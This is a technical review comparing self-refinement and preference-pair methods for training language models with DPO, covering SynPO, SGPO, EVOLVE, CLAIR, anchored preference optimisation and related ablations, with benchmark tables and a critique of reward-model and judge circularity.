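| Prompts per iteration | 50,000, written by the model | 5,000, then 10,000, from UltraFeedback |
| Scorer for the filter | ArmoRM | Skywork reward model |
| Training method | SimPO | DPO |

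The references seem the most likely cause. UltraFeedback's preferred answers come from a range of models, many of them weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. Zeng and colleagues' starting model had already gone through DPO on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so it had learned to favour answers of this kind before SynPO began. A refiner trained on 10,000 more of them can add little, which would explain one good iteration followed by a stall. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports this explanation, since it reports experiments in which the quality of the chosen answers had the most influence on DPO's results. Sampling-and-ranking isn't limited by a fixed set of references, and it benefits from a stronger starting model because it can only select from what the model already writes.

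The choice of scorer looks less important, because EVOLVE performed about as well with ArmoRM as with Skywork. The training method is harder to rule out, because Dong and colleagues searched six values of SimPO's main setting for every training run, and researchers seldom tune a baseline from another paper that carefully. Less careful tuning may also explain the weak sampling-and-ranking results in Dong and colleagues' own paper. Repeating Zeng and colleagues' run, changing only the references to GPT-4 Turbo's answers, would do much to settle the question.

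### SGPO: smaller steps with a single model

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *SGPO*, kept the references but asked for smaller improvements. They object that SynPO's refiner is a separate model, which stops matching the model whose answers it rewrites. They also argue that very large improvements are hard for a model to learn from. In SGPO, one model both answers and refines, depending on its prompt.

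To teach the model to refine, Lee and colleagues took about 7,000 prompts with reference answers and had the initial model answer them too. They gave GPT-4 Turbo both answers, labelling the model's as low quality and the reference as high quality. They told it to improve the weaker answer while staying close to that answer's wording, and to write nothing better than the reference. The resulting training targets are edits of the model's own answers, unlike SynPO's. Lee and colleagues also added answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch.

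They then removed outliers according to perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity}(y\mid x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word), $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. A low value means that the model could easily have written the text itself. Lee and colleagues sorted the answers by this value and took the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. They discarded answers that fell outside this range by more than 1.5 times its width. If the two values were 4 and 8, for example, the upper cut-off would be 14. Between 11,500 and 13,100 of roughly 14,000 answers remained, depending on the model.

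This filter doesn't measure quality, so along with garbled text it removes excellent answers that the model would almost never have produced. Lee and colleagues accept this loss in return for improvements within the model's reach.

After this training, the model answered about 60,800 UltraFeedback prompts and rewrote each answer using UltraFeedback's preferred answer as a reference. The rewrite always became the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one, and DPO training then used these pairs. Because no scorer picked the pairs, selection could not inflate the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

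#### Do the rewrites win?

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as judge. On two datasets, the edited targets beat the initial model's answers in 87.0% and 86.5% of comparisons, and beat the references in 50.5% and 45.0%. These results roughly match the editing instructions. But GPT-4 Turbo also made the edits it judged, and the comparisons cover the training examples, not the trained model's rewrites.

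The judge compared 500 rewrites from the trained Llama3 refiner with the references, and with rewrites by the same model before it had learned to refine. The trained refiner won about 70% of the time in both cases. Its win rate against the references is odd, because the rewrites it was trained on only tied with them. The refiner could see both the draft and the reference, so it may have combined the best of each. Or the judge may have favored the GPT-4 Turbo style that the refiner had picked up. The question was also slanted against the references, because the judge had to say which answer better *refined* the draft, and the references were never refinements of it. None of these comparisons put the trained model's rewrite against the draft it replaced, although each preference pair encodes that comparison.

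The sample rewrites that Lee and colleagues present as improvements vary in quality. One corrects a wrong answer about whether a phrase contains a proper noun. In another, a user tells the model to keep its answers under 200 words, and the rewrite opens by repeating that instruction word for word, as if the model were setting the limit.

#### Benchmark gains

SGPO raised length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates from 5.8% to 25.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.3% to 20.6% for Llama3-8B. Ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback's existing pairs reached 9.2% and 14.3%. On Arena-Hard, SGPO scored 41.2% and 21.8%, compared with 23.9% and 12.7% for DPO.

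Two variants with a separate refiner did much worse, scoring at most 11.6% on AlpacaEval. Lee and colleagues see this as support for using one model to both generate and refine responses. But that shared model had also trained on thousands of texts by GPT-4 Turbo before DPO, while the models that entered DPO in the variants had not. This difference could explain part of the gap, since SynPO's experiments showed how much such imitation can achieve by itself. A test on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B doesn't help separate the two explanations, because all four versions scored between 2.9% and 3.5%.

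A better comparison kept the source of the rejected answers fixed and changed only the chosen ones. After correction for length, Llama3 reached 20.6% with the rewrites as chosen answers and 15.0% with the references. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from an attainable rewrite than from the reference itself. The gap was far larger before the correction, at 26.2% against 10.2%, so the model also learned to write longer answers from the rewrites.

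### Whether a fixed reference prevents drift

Dong and colleagues write that their small set of high-quality data "prevents the model from deviating during training". There is something to this. Suppose a refiner reproduced the references perfectly. In the earlier split of a score into quality and error, the average error would then change by

$$\Delta\bar e=\bar e_{\text{references}}-\bar e_{\text{originals}}$$

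and stop there. If the scorer overrates long answers, the rewrites could become as long as the references but no longer. A loop that only chases a score has no such stopping point.

Actual refiners don't reproduce the references, and SynPO's works on new prompts that have none, so errors can get through. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Mistral answered 34.7% of the problems correctly before SynPO and 36.4% after one iteration, but only 25.3% after three, before recovering to 31.1%. Between the first and third iterations, its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 13.3% to 31.7%. This is drift, at least in mathematics, and it happened even though the references were in place throughout. Llama3 improved on the same test, from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the scorers, because ArmoRM, used with Llama3, filters out wrong answers better than the tiny PairRM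 used with Mistral. If they are right, the references didn't keep the errors out, and the pipeline still depended on a good scorer.

That dependence probably grows with each iteration. The references stay the same while the model improves, and SynPO drops each reference that no longer outscores the model's own answer. A growing share of the remaining references are therefore there only because of scoring errors.

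The model also picks up traits of the reference answers, and length is the easiest to track. AlpacaEval's length correction generally lowers the win rates of models that write longer answers than the baseline and raises those of models that write shorter ones. Before SynPO, Mistral's raw win rate of 3.6% was below its corrected rate of 6.6%. After four iterations on GPT-4 Turbo's references, the raw rate was higher, at 36.4% against 34.0%, which suggests that its answers had become much longer. In Zeng and colleagues' rerun with UltraFeedback's references, the raw rate fell from 23.1% to 18.2% between iterations while the corrected rate barely moved, so those answers probably became shorter. We can't tell from the benchmark whether the traits picked up from GPT-4 Turbo are good ones, because GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge.

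SGPO's answers seem to have kept getting longer even though its references never changed. Lee and colleagues ran a second round of preference training without retraining the model to refine. Raw win rates rose by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5 and 8.3 for Llama3, but length-corrected rates fell by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5 and rose by only 1.8 for Llama3. By then, the references may have had little influence on the rewrites. In a separate test with Qwen2.5, withholding the references during refinement lowered the length-corrected win rate only from 25.2% to 24.1%.

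## EVOLVE: training a model on chains of its own refinements

SGPO performed almost as well when Lee and colleagues withheld the references during refinement, so a model might be able to refine its answers without them. EVOLVE, called ARIES in earlier versions, tests this by having a model answer a prompt, rewrite its answer several times and then train on pairs of those versions. No reference answer limits how far the rewrites can drift, so the method depends on whether the model can improve its own answers and on how the pairs are labeled.

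### Most small models could not refine at first

Zeng and colleagues first checked whether common open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could already refine their own answers. The refined answers often scored no better than the originals, and sometimes worse. Zeng and colleagues conclude that language models show "no clear evidence of inherent Self-Refinement". That is too broad, since GPT-4 improved its dialogue replies in *Self-Refine*, but it is a fair warning about small models. It also undermines any pipeline that relies on an off-the-shelf small model's rewrites being better than its drafts.

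Unlike the later scores, these first ones were given before the models had trained on the scorer's choices and before anyone had filtered the answers. The scorer could still have missed real improvements, but nothing in the setup biased it toward either version.

### Training the model to rewrite

EVOLVE therefore trains the model to refine answers. It combines two losses, one for answering a prompt directly and one for improving an existing answer. The derivation behind DPO also applies to rewriting, and a simple version shows what a refinement loss trains the model to do.

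Let $d$ be a draft answer to the prompt $x$, and let $p(y \succ d)$ be the probability that a rewrite $y$ is preferred to it. The refiner should produce rewrites that are likely to win, without moving far from the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,d)}\big[p(y\succ d)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,d)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,d)\big).$$

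The KL term measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart. The optimal policy, meaning the refiner that does best on this objective, is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x,d)=\frac{1}{Z(x,d)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,d)\;e^{\,p(y\succ d)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best refiner thus takes the rewrites it would have produced anyway and gives more weight to those that beat the draft. A copy of the draft ties with it, so its $p$ is one half. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a rewrite that is certain to win gains $e^{5}$, or about 148 times, as much weight as a copy does.

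Nobody can compute $Z$ in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. It cancels when we compare two rewrites of the same draft. Take a preference pair, use the rejected answer $y_l$ as the draft, and compare the chosen answer $y_w$ with a plain copy of $y_l$. If the label is certain, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_w\mid x,y_l)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,y_l)}{\pi^{*}(y_l\mid x,y_l)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x,y_l)}=1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12.$$

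A refinement loss can penalise the squared distance between the left-hand side and one half. Training then teaches the model to turn the worse answer into the better one instead of repeating it. The combined loss adds this to the loss on direct answers:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{direct}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refine}},$$

with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Both parts change the same weights, so practice at rewriting could also improve first attempts.

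The preference labels on the pairs are the refinement loss's only measure of quality. If those labels favour long or confident answers, the optimal refiner makes drafts longer or more confident.

### From one prompt to one pair

The model answers a prompt $x$ with $y_1$. It then receives $x$, $y_1$ and an instruction to improve the answer, and writes $y_2$. It rewrites $y_2$ as $y_3$ and $y_3$ as $y_4$.

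Zeng and colleagues built a preference pair from these four answers in two ways. The first scores the answers with the Skywork reward model and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The second uses no reward model and always marks $y_4$ as chosen and $y_1$ as rejected.

Suppose Skywork gives the four answers scores of 2, 5, 4 and 1. The first method pairs $y_2$ with $y_4$ and makes the final rewrite the *rejected* answer, so the model is trained to treat the last two rounds as having made the answer worse. The rule pairs $y_4$ with $y_1$ and makes the final rewrite the *chosen* answer. If Skywork's scores are correct for this prompt, the rule's label is backwards, because $y_1$ scored higher than $y_4$.

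The rule can fail often even when refinement improves answers on average. If three rounds raise average quality by half a standard deviation, and the quality of $y_4$ is unrelated to that of $y_1$, then $y_4$ is the better answer in only 64% of pairs. A rewrite usually resembles its draft, and with a correlation of 0.8 between their quality, the figure rises to 79%. By comparison, the selector in the earlier best-and-worst-of-four example ordered 89% of its pairs correctly, even though its scores were half error.

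The rule keeps selection from inflating the gap, but it also rewards every consistent difference between first and fourth answers, whether or not that difference is an improvement. For example, if the model adds a closing summary each time it rewrites, it learns that closing summaries are better.

### What each part of the method contributes

Zeng and colleagues changed these components one at a time and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 without refinement at test time. The table gives length-corrected win rates after two training iterations. The last row is the study's ordinary sampling-and-ranking baseline, which started at 17.9%.

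| Source of the four answers | How the pair is labelled | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement chain | Highest and lowest score | 45.0 |
| Parallel samples | Highest and lowest score | 40.7 |
| Refinement chain | $y_4$ over $y_1$, no reward model | 28.4 |
| Parallel samples, ordinary sampling-and-ranking | Highest and lowest score | 34.1 |

Both versions use refinement chains, so the difference between them isolates the effect of labelling with the reward model. Letting Skywork choose the pair raises the result from 28.4% to 45.0%. This 16.6-point gain is by far the largest effect in the table.

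The difference between 45.0% and 40.7% isolates the chain. In the parallel version, the model writes four separate answers to the same prompt, and selection works in the same way. Writing the answers as successive rewrites adds 4.3 points. With 805 test questions, a difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points if we treat the two results as independent, so 4.3 points is suggestive but not secure. (Both models answered the same questions, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise, but another training run could shift either figure.)

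The 4.3 points are some evidence that refinement improved the answers. Four versions of one answer are likely to differ less than four fresh attempts, so the selector has a narrower range to choose from. Without any improvement, the chain would probably have done slightly worse than parallel sampling, but it did better.

The parallel version also beat ordinary sampling-and-ranking by 6.6 points, although both methods draw separate answers and keep the best and worst. The most likely cause is the refinement training, which would mean that learning to rewrite also improves first attempts. This interpretation is less certain than the other two because the runs may differ in other ways.

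In the bottom two rows, the model reached 28.4% with refinement but no reward model, and 34.1% with a reward model but no refinement. The rule still lifted the model well above the baseline's starting point, so its pairs contain useful information. But someone who could use only one of the two would do better with the reward model.

### Is it the draft or the instruction?

In a refinement chain, unlike in parallel sampling, the prompt for every answer after the first includes a draft and an instruction to write something better. The instruction alone might account for much of any improvement. Ma, Tian and colleagues report in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM with Inference-Free Self-Refinement* that models can produce preferred answers from a fixed refining instruction with no specific feedback, and even with no initial answer to refine.

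This seems to conflict with the finding that small models often fail to improve their drafts, but both could be true. A model that is shown its draft may stay close to it and repeat its mistakes, while the same instruction without a draft lets the model start again. The wording of the instruction probably matters too.

EVOLVE lacks a control in which the model generates four answers in parallel, under the refining instruction but without a draft. If pairs made from those answers trained the model as well as the chains did, the 4.3 points would come from asking for a better answer rather than from revising one. That would help developers, because parallel answers can be generated all at once, whereas each answer in a chain can be generated only after the one before it.

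### Scores across rounds

Zeng and colleagues also compared four strategies for generating answers, using the mean score in each round. Parallel sampling is a natural baseline because its expected mean stays flat from one "round" to the next. If the mean rises along a chain, something in the refining prompt has shifted the distribution.

Averages over unfiltered answers are completely free of selection effects only before training. Skywork picks the pairs for the first training iteration, and some of its picks reflect its own errors. The model learns from those pairs, so its answers to new prompts in the second iteration may have more of whatever Skywork overrates, which would raise the average even if nobody filters the new answers. In the terms of the earlier split, selection has moved part of $\Delta\bar e$ into the model's weights. Skywork's scores for answers to test prompts can be inflated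 in the same way, because new prompts protect against memorising the training data but not against a bias in the scorer.

The refined answers' scores eventually stopped rising. One would expect a plateau from a model that can only rework what it already knows, and it is evidence against the idea that such a loop could keep improving answers indefinitely. But it doesn't establish that quality peaked at the same point, because scores can level off while answers are still getting better in ways the scorer can't detect, or after quality has begun to fall.

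### Checks outside Skywork

The circularity would matter less if other measures gave the same result. Zeng and colleagues used several, some more independent than others.

Zeng and colleagues used ArmoRM, the reward model that SynPO used with Llama3, in two checks. In one, they counted the pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one, first with Skywork and then with ArmoRM. Both counts are informative for pairs made by rule, but only ArmoRM's is informative for pairs selected using Skywork's scores. Even then, agreement between two reward models may reflect a shared bias, as Gao and colleagues warned.

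The other check replaced Skywork with ArmoRM throughout the pipeline, and EVOLVE performed about as well. This is stronger evidence because it measures the trained model, and it suggests the gains are unlikely to depend on a quirk of Skywork. But a bias that both reward models share, such as a preference for tidy formatting, would remain after the swap.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are more independent of the selector because GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses. EVOLVE gets its best results on both when the trained model refines its answers at test time. Zeng and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model then reaches 62.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction and 50.3% on Arena-Hard, surpassing GPT-4o. The raw AlpacaEval 2 rate is 63.3%, only a point higher, so extra length explains little of the result. The comparison with GPT-4o is less impressive than it sounds, because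 refinement gives the small model several attempts at each question. GPT-4 Turbo is also an automated judge, and a model trained to score well with one such judge may score well with another for qualities that people wouldn't value.

Zeng and colleagues report that EVOLVE improved accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, even though training targeted neither. Because math problems have known answers, this is the best evidence in the study that the method does more than raise judges' scores. But math is a narrow part of what the model does, and accuracy and judged quality can move by very different amounts. The sampling-and-ranking baseline nearly doubled its AlpacaEval win rate while its MATH accuracy rose by less than two points. Math accuracy can rule out some kinds of damage, but it can't confirm that people would find the answers much better when the win rate doubles.

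Zeng and colleagues report no human evaluation, either of $y_4$ against $y_1$ or of the trained model's answers against those of the model it started from. A few hundred blind human comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_4$, sampled before any selection, would test the central assumption directly. They would be most useful on the prompts where Skywork scores rise most, because those gains are the most likely to be overestimated.

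### Self-Rewarding and SPIN

Zeng and colleagues also compared EVOLVE with Self-Rewarding and SPIN, neither of which uses a separate reward model. SPIN always labels an existing reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, so the model has less to learn from as the two answers become more alike.

If the full version of EVOLVE beat either method, that would not show that refinement was responsible, because EVOLVE also learns from Skywork's judgements, which account for 16.6 points in its ablation. A fairer comparison for both is the version of EVOLVE that labels pairs by rule. Like SPIN, it uses fixed labels, but it replaces the reference answer with the model's fourth attempt. The quality of the reference therefore no longer limits the model, but there is also no assurance that someone else wrote the better answer.

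## CLAIR: whether better chosen answers are enough to train a better model

When EVOLVE labels pairs by rule, it relies on a small model's last rewrite being better than its first answer. CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) relies on a similar assumption, but it is safer because a stronger model does the rewriting. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each prompt and GPT-4 Turbo revised the answer. The revision became the chosen answer and the original became the rejected one.

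CLAIR isn't self-refinement, so good results wouldn't mean that Llama could have improved its answers alone. But the team also trained Llama on answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch for the same prompts. Because GPT-4 Turbo produced the chosen answers in both cases, comparing the two can test whether revision adds anything beyond the benefit of using a stronger model.

### Four sets of pairs from the same prompts

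GPT-4 Turbo's instructions were to act as a teacher, make a student's answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy everything that needed no correction. In one example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is to it. Llama's answer counts two Paris restaurants, then three a line later. The revision keeps Llama's outline and corrects the count, but it also mentions the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which doesn't help the user.

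D'Oosterlinck and colleagues drew 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and made pairs of answers in four ways. The table gives two measures of how similar the two answers in a pair are: the share of their combined vocabulary that appears in both, and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared vocabulary | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
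| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's original | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Llama's better answer of two, according to GPT-4 Turbo | Llama's other answer | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two existing answers by other models | The worse one | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

The off-policy answers are shorter, which keeps their edit count down. Filtering removed revisions that changed the length too much, leaving about 29,000 pairs in each set except the on-policy one, which kept 32,000.

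D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe CLAIR's pairs as the most similar "by a wide margin". This is true compared with the fresh answers, but two separate attempts by Llama are nearly as similar as an original and its revision. More than 1,100 edits is also a lot for a minimal revision.

### Results by dataset and training method

The team trained Llama on each dataset with five methods: DPO, plain imitation of the chosen answers, KTO-pair, and two new methods called APO-zero and APO-down. KTO-pair pushes the chosen answer's gain in probability above a moving threshold and the rejected answer's below it. APO-zero raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, while APO-down lowers both, the rejected ones further.

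The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers. Llama initially scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the model for 18 passes over the data and tested it after each one. These are the average changes across the 18 tests, in percentage points, from the 2025 journal version of their paper, with the June result first and the August result second.

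| Training method | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1.7 / +2.8 | +0.6 / +2.7 | −0.7 / +2.9 | −6.9 / −4.4 |
| KTO-pair | +0.8 / +2.9 | −0.5 / +1.1 | −2.9 / +1.2 | −5.2 / +0.5 |
| Imitation | −1.6 / +0.9 | −0.9 / +2.6 | −1.6 / +0.4 | +0.5 / +2.7 |
| APO-zero | +2.9 / +4.4 | 0.0 / +2.2 | −2.0 / +1.3 | −2.7 / −12.0 |
| APO-down | −5.2 / −3.6 | +1.6 / +3.1 | +0.6 / +3.5 | −12.5 / +0.2 |

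Some of these figures look like mistakes. In the last column, the August results for APO-zero and APO-down are probably swapped, since otherwise the same models would do far worse on one set of questions and far better on the other. The June average for imitation on off-policy pairs is higher than the best single result the paper gives for that run, which is impossible. Neither problem affects the CLAIR column.

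The paper's headline result is a gain of 7.65 points for CLAIR with APO-zero, which closes 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. This is the best of 18 results on the June questions, so some of the gain is luck. On the August questions, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points, and the best gains for the other three datasets were between 4.80 and 5.35. A single score on 988 questions, the size of the June set, has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences mean little. The averages are more reliable evidence, and CLAIR with APO-zero has the highest average on both versions.

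About four of the 7.65 points come from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, which tests academic subjects, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. The 29,000 revisions are unlikely to have taught Llama so many new facts, so much of the gain probably comes from a change in how it answers.

For AlpacaEval, the team tested the two best MixEval-Hard checkpoints from each run. The average changes in length-corrected win rate were:

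| Training method | CLAIR | On-policy judge | Off-policy judge | Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +2.7 | +5.0 | +2.9 | −2.9 |
| KTO-pair | +4.3 | +3.0 | −5.7 | +0.7 |
| Imitation | −0.5 | +1.3 | −22.3 | +7.0 |
| APO-zero | +5.1 | +5.5 | −2.4 | +0.9 |
| APO-down | −6.3 | +7.6 | +2.4 | +1.9 |

Here, Llama improved more when trained on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of Llama's own answers than when trained on CLAIR data. The 7.0-point result for imitating fresh answers is less certain, because that model's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that the length correction can fail for a model that rarely writes answers as short as the baseline's.

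### Why fresh answers trained worse than revisions

With DPO, the CLAIR-trained model beat the one trained on fresh answers by about 5 points on the June questions and 7 on the August ones. With imitation, the model trained on fresh answers scored about 2 points higher on both. The fresh answers were at least as good to imitate and became harmful only when the model also learned from the contrast with its own answers, so better chosen answers are not enough to train a better model.

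D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the harm to irrelevant differences. A fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo may differ from Llama's in tone, layout, length and much else, and DPO can use any of these to lower its loss. A revision changes less of the answer, so a larger share of the differences should be improvements.

A result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps explain why irrelevant differences could do so much damage. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

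$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the value in the CLAIR experiments, the exponent is 10. Suppose 60% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers and 30% of Llama's contain a bulleted list, and the answers differ in no other way. Perfect imitation would bring Llama to 60%. The DPO formula multiplies Llama's odds of using a list by $3.5^{10}$, or about 276,000, so almost every answer would have one. Real training stops well short of this, and the formula doesn't strictly apply to revisions, which depend on the originals. But the example shows that DPO can exaggerate a difference instead of copying it.

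Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) produced this effect on purpose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. EVOLVE's rule could similarly exaggerate a refiner's habits, such as adding closing summaries.

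Similarity alone doesn't explain the results, though. The off-policy pairs have the least vocabulary in common, yet DPO did much better on them than on the fresh answers. This is probably because their chosen and rejected answers both come from a mixture of models, so differences in style often reverse from one pair to the next. Irrelevant differences may do the most harm when they are consistent, as in the fresh-answer set, where the chosen answer is always in GPT-4 Turbo's style and the rejected answer is always in Llama's.

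Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, partly test whether better chosen answers are enough. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT with answers from a weaker Mistral model and labelled the same pairs in two ways. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct began with an AlpacaEval win rate of 14.2%. DPO raised it to 20.0% when a reward model chose the winner, but lowered it to 10.3% when Gemma's answer always won. Gemma's answers had consistent quirks, such as more emojis, which the trained model picked up. But always choosing Gemma also reversed about 30% of the reward model's labels, so worse labels may explain part of the drop.

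Huang and Goyal then combined improvement and similarity in one measure:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{\Delta e+\Delta p+1}.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward-model score, $\Delta e$ is the number of token edits between the answers, and $\Delta p$ is the difference in their log-probabilities under the starting model. Across datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score gap alone. Using DCRM to pick new pairs from the same pools of answers gave gains of between almost nothing and 2.3 points over the usual method of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

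Training on pairs chosen only for their similarity, regardless of the score gap, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat from 12.6% to 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full measure. Nearly identical answers have few irrelevant differences, but they may also lack useful ones.

### When the model already writes better answers

A preference label ranks two answers but doesn't show whether either is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose own answers usually score 9 out of 10 being trained on pairs in which the chosen answer scores 8 and the rejected one scores 6.

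Suppose that 90% of the model's answers to a prompt are worth 9, 5% are worth 8 and 5% are worth 6, for an average of 8.8. DPO could change these shares in several ways.

| Change in probability | 8-point answers | 6-point answers | Rest of the probability | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen up, rejected down | 40% | 0.6% | 9-point answers | 8.6 |
| Both down | 2.5% | 0.04% | 9-point answers | 9.0 |
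| Both down | 2.5% | 0.04% | 90% 9-point answers, the rest nonsense worth 3 | 8.5 |

In every row, the chosen answers become 64 times more probable relative to the rejected ones. If we treat each kind of answer as a single answer, the DPO loss with $\beta=0.1$ is 0.51 each time, so it is the same for a change that improves the model as for two that make it worse. Whether lowering the probability of both kinds of answer is bad depends on which answers become more probable instead.

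Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) gives developers more control over the direction. Write $u(y)=\beta\log R(y)$, where $R(y)$ is how many times likelier training has made an answer. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(u(y_w))+\sigma(u(y_l)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(u(y_w))-\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big).$$

APO-zero always pushes $u(y_w)$ up and $u(y_l)$ down. In APO-down, the first term pushes the chosen answer down, while the second widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. At the very start, their effects on the chosen answer cancel exactly, so only the rejected answer is pushed down. Once a gap opens, the downward push on the chosen answer is stronger than the upward one. In both methods, the push weakens as the probabilities move away from their starting values. But neither loss specifies where the lost probability should go, so the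 outcome in the last row of the table remains possible.

APO-zero should suit chosen answers that are better than the model's own, and APO-down should suit worse ones. The CLAIR results fit this well, since APO-zero did best and APO-down did worst. The off-policy results fit too, because weaker models than Llama wrote about 80% of the chosen answers and APO-down had the highest averages. For Llama's own judged answers, APO-zero had the best single checkpoints but APO-down had better averages. With GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers, imitation did better than APO-zero, even though APO-zero should have suited them.

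On held-out pairs, DPO behaved first like APO-zero and then like APO-down, so for CLAIR it ended up pushing in the wrong direction. The similarity of the paired answers may have made this worse. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, DPO is especially prone to lowering the chosen answer's probability when the two answers differ little. Bielik's developers countered this with a variant called DPO-Positive. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes another remedy, which guarantees a lower bound on the chosen answer's probability. Some developers avoid the problem by imitating the edits. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) does this with edited reasoning and leaves a systematic comparison with DPO to future work.

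In practice, chosen answers can be useful even when they are worse than the model's own. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Imitating the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In a larger experiment, they trained the open model Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those by a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with Tülu's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's ratings. The model can apparently learn what makes one answer better than another and improve beyond the quality of the examples.

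Pairs of strong answers can be worse training data than pairs of weak ones. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version, DPO lowered Tülu's score and reduced the probability it assigned to both answers. They suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good answers.

### Which answers to pair

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* bases its emphasis on chosen answers largely on two comparisons. Higher-scoring chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval when the score gap between chosen and rejected answers was held roughly constant, while widening that gap with the chosen answers fixed added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. The paper measures quality by reward-model score, so these comparisons show the effect of higher-scoring answers, which are not necessarily better.

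Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu model but reached a different conclusion. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, benchmark results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen answers helped little once they were as good as the model's own. The two findings are compatible if the low-scoring chosen answers in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were worse than the model's own, but neither study tested this.

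In work on repeated sampling, Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, which makes the gap as wide as possible, gave worse results as the number of samples increased. They also compared 21 pairings on each of four models. These are the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates when the chosen answer is always the highest scorer of 200.

| Rejected answer | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 Instruct | Mistral base | Mistral Instruct |
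|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scorer | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| One below | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| At the mean | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| One above | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| Two above | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

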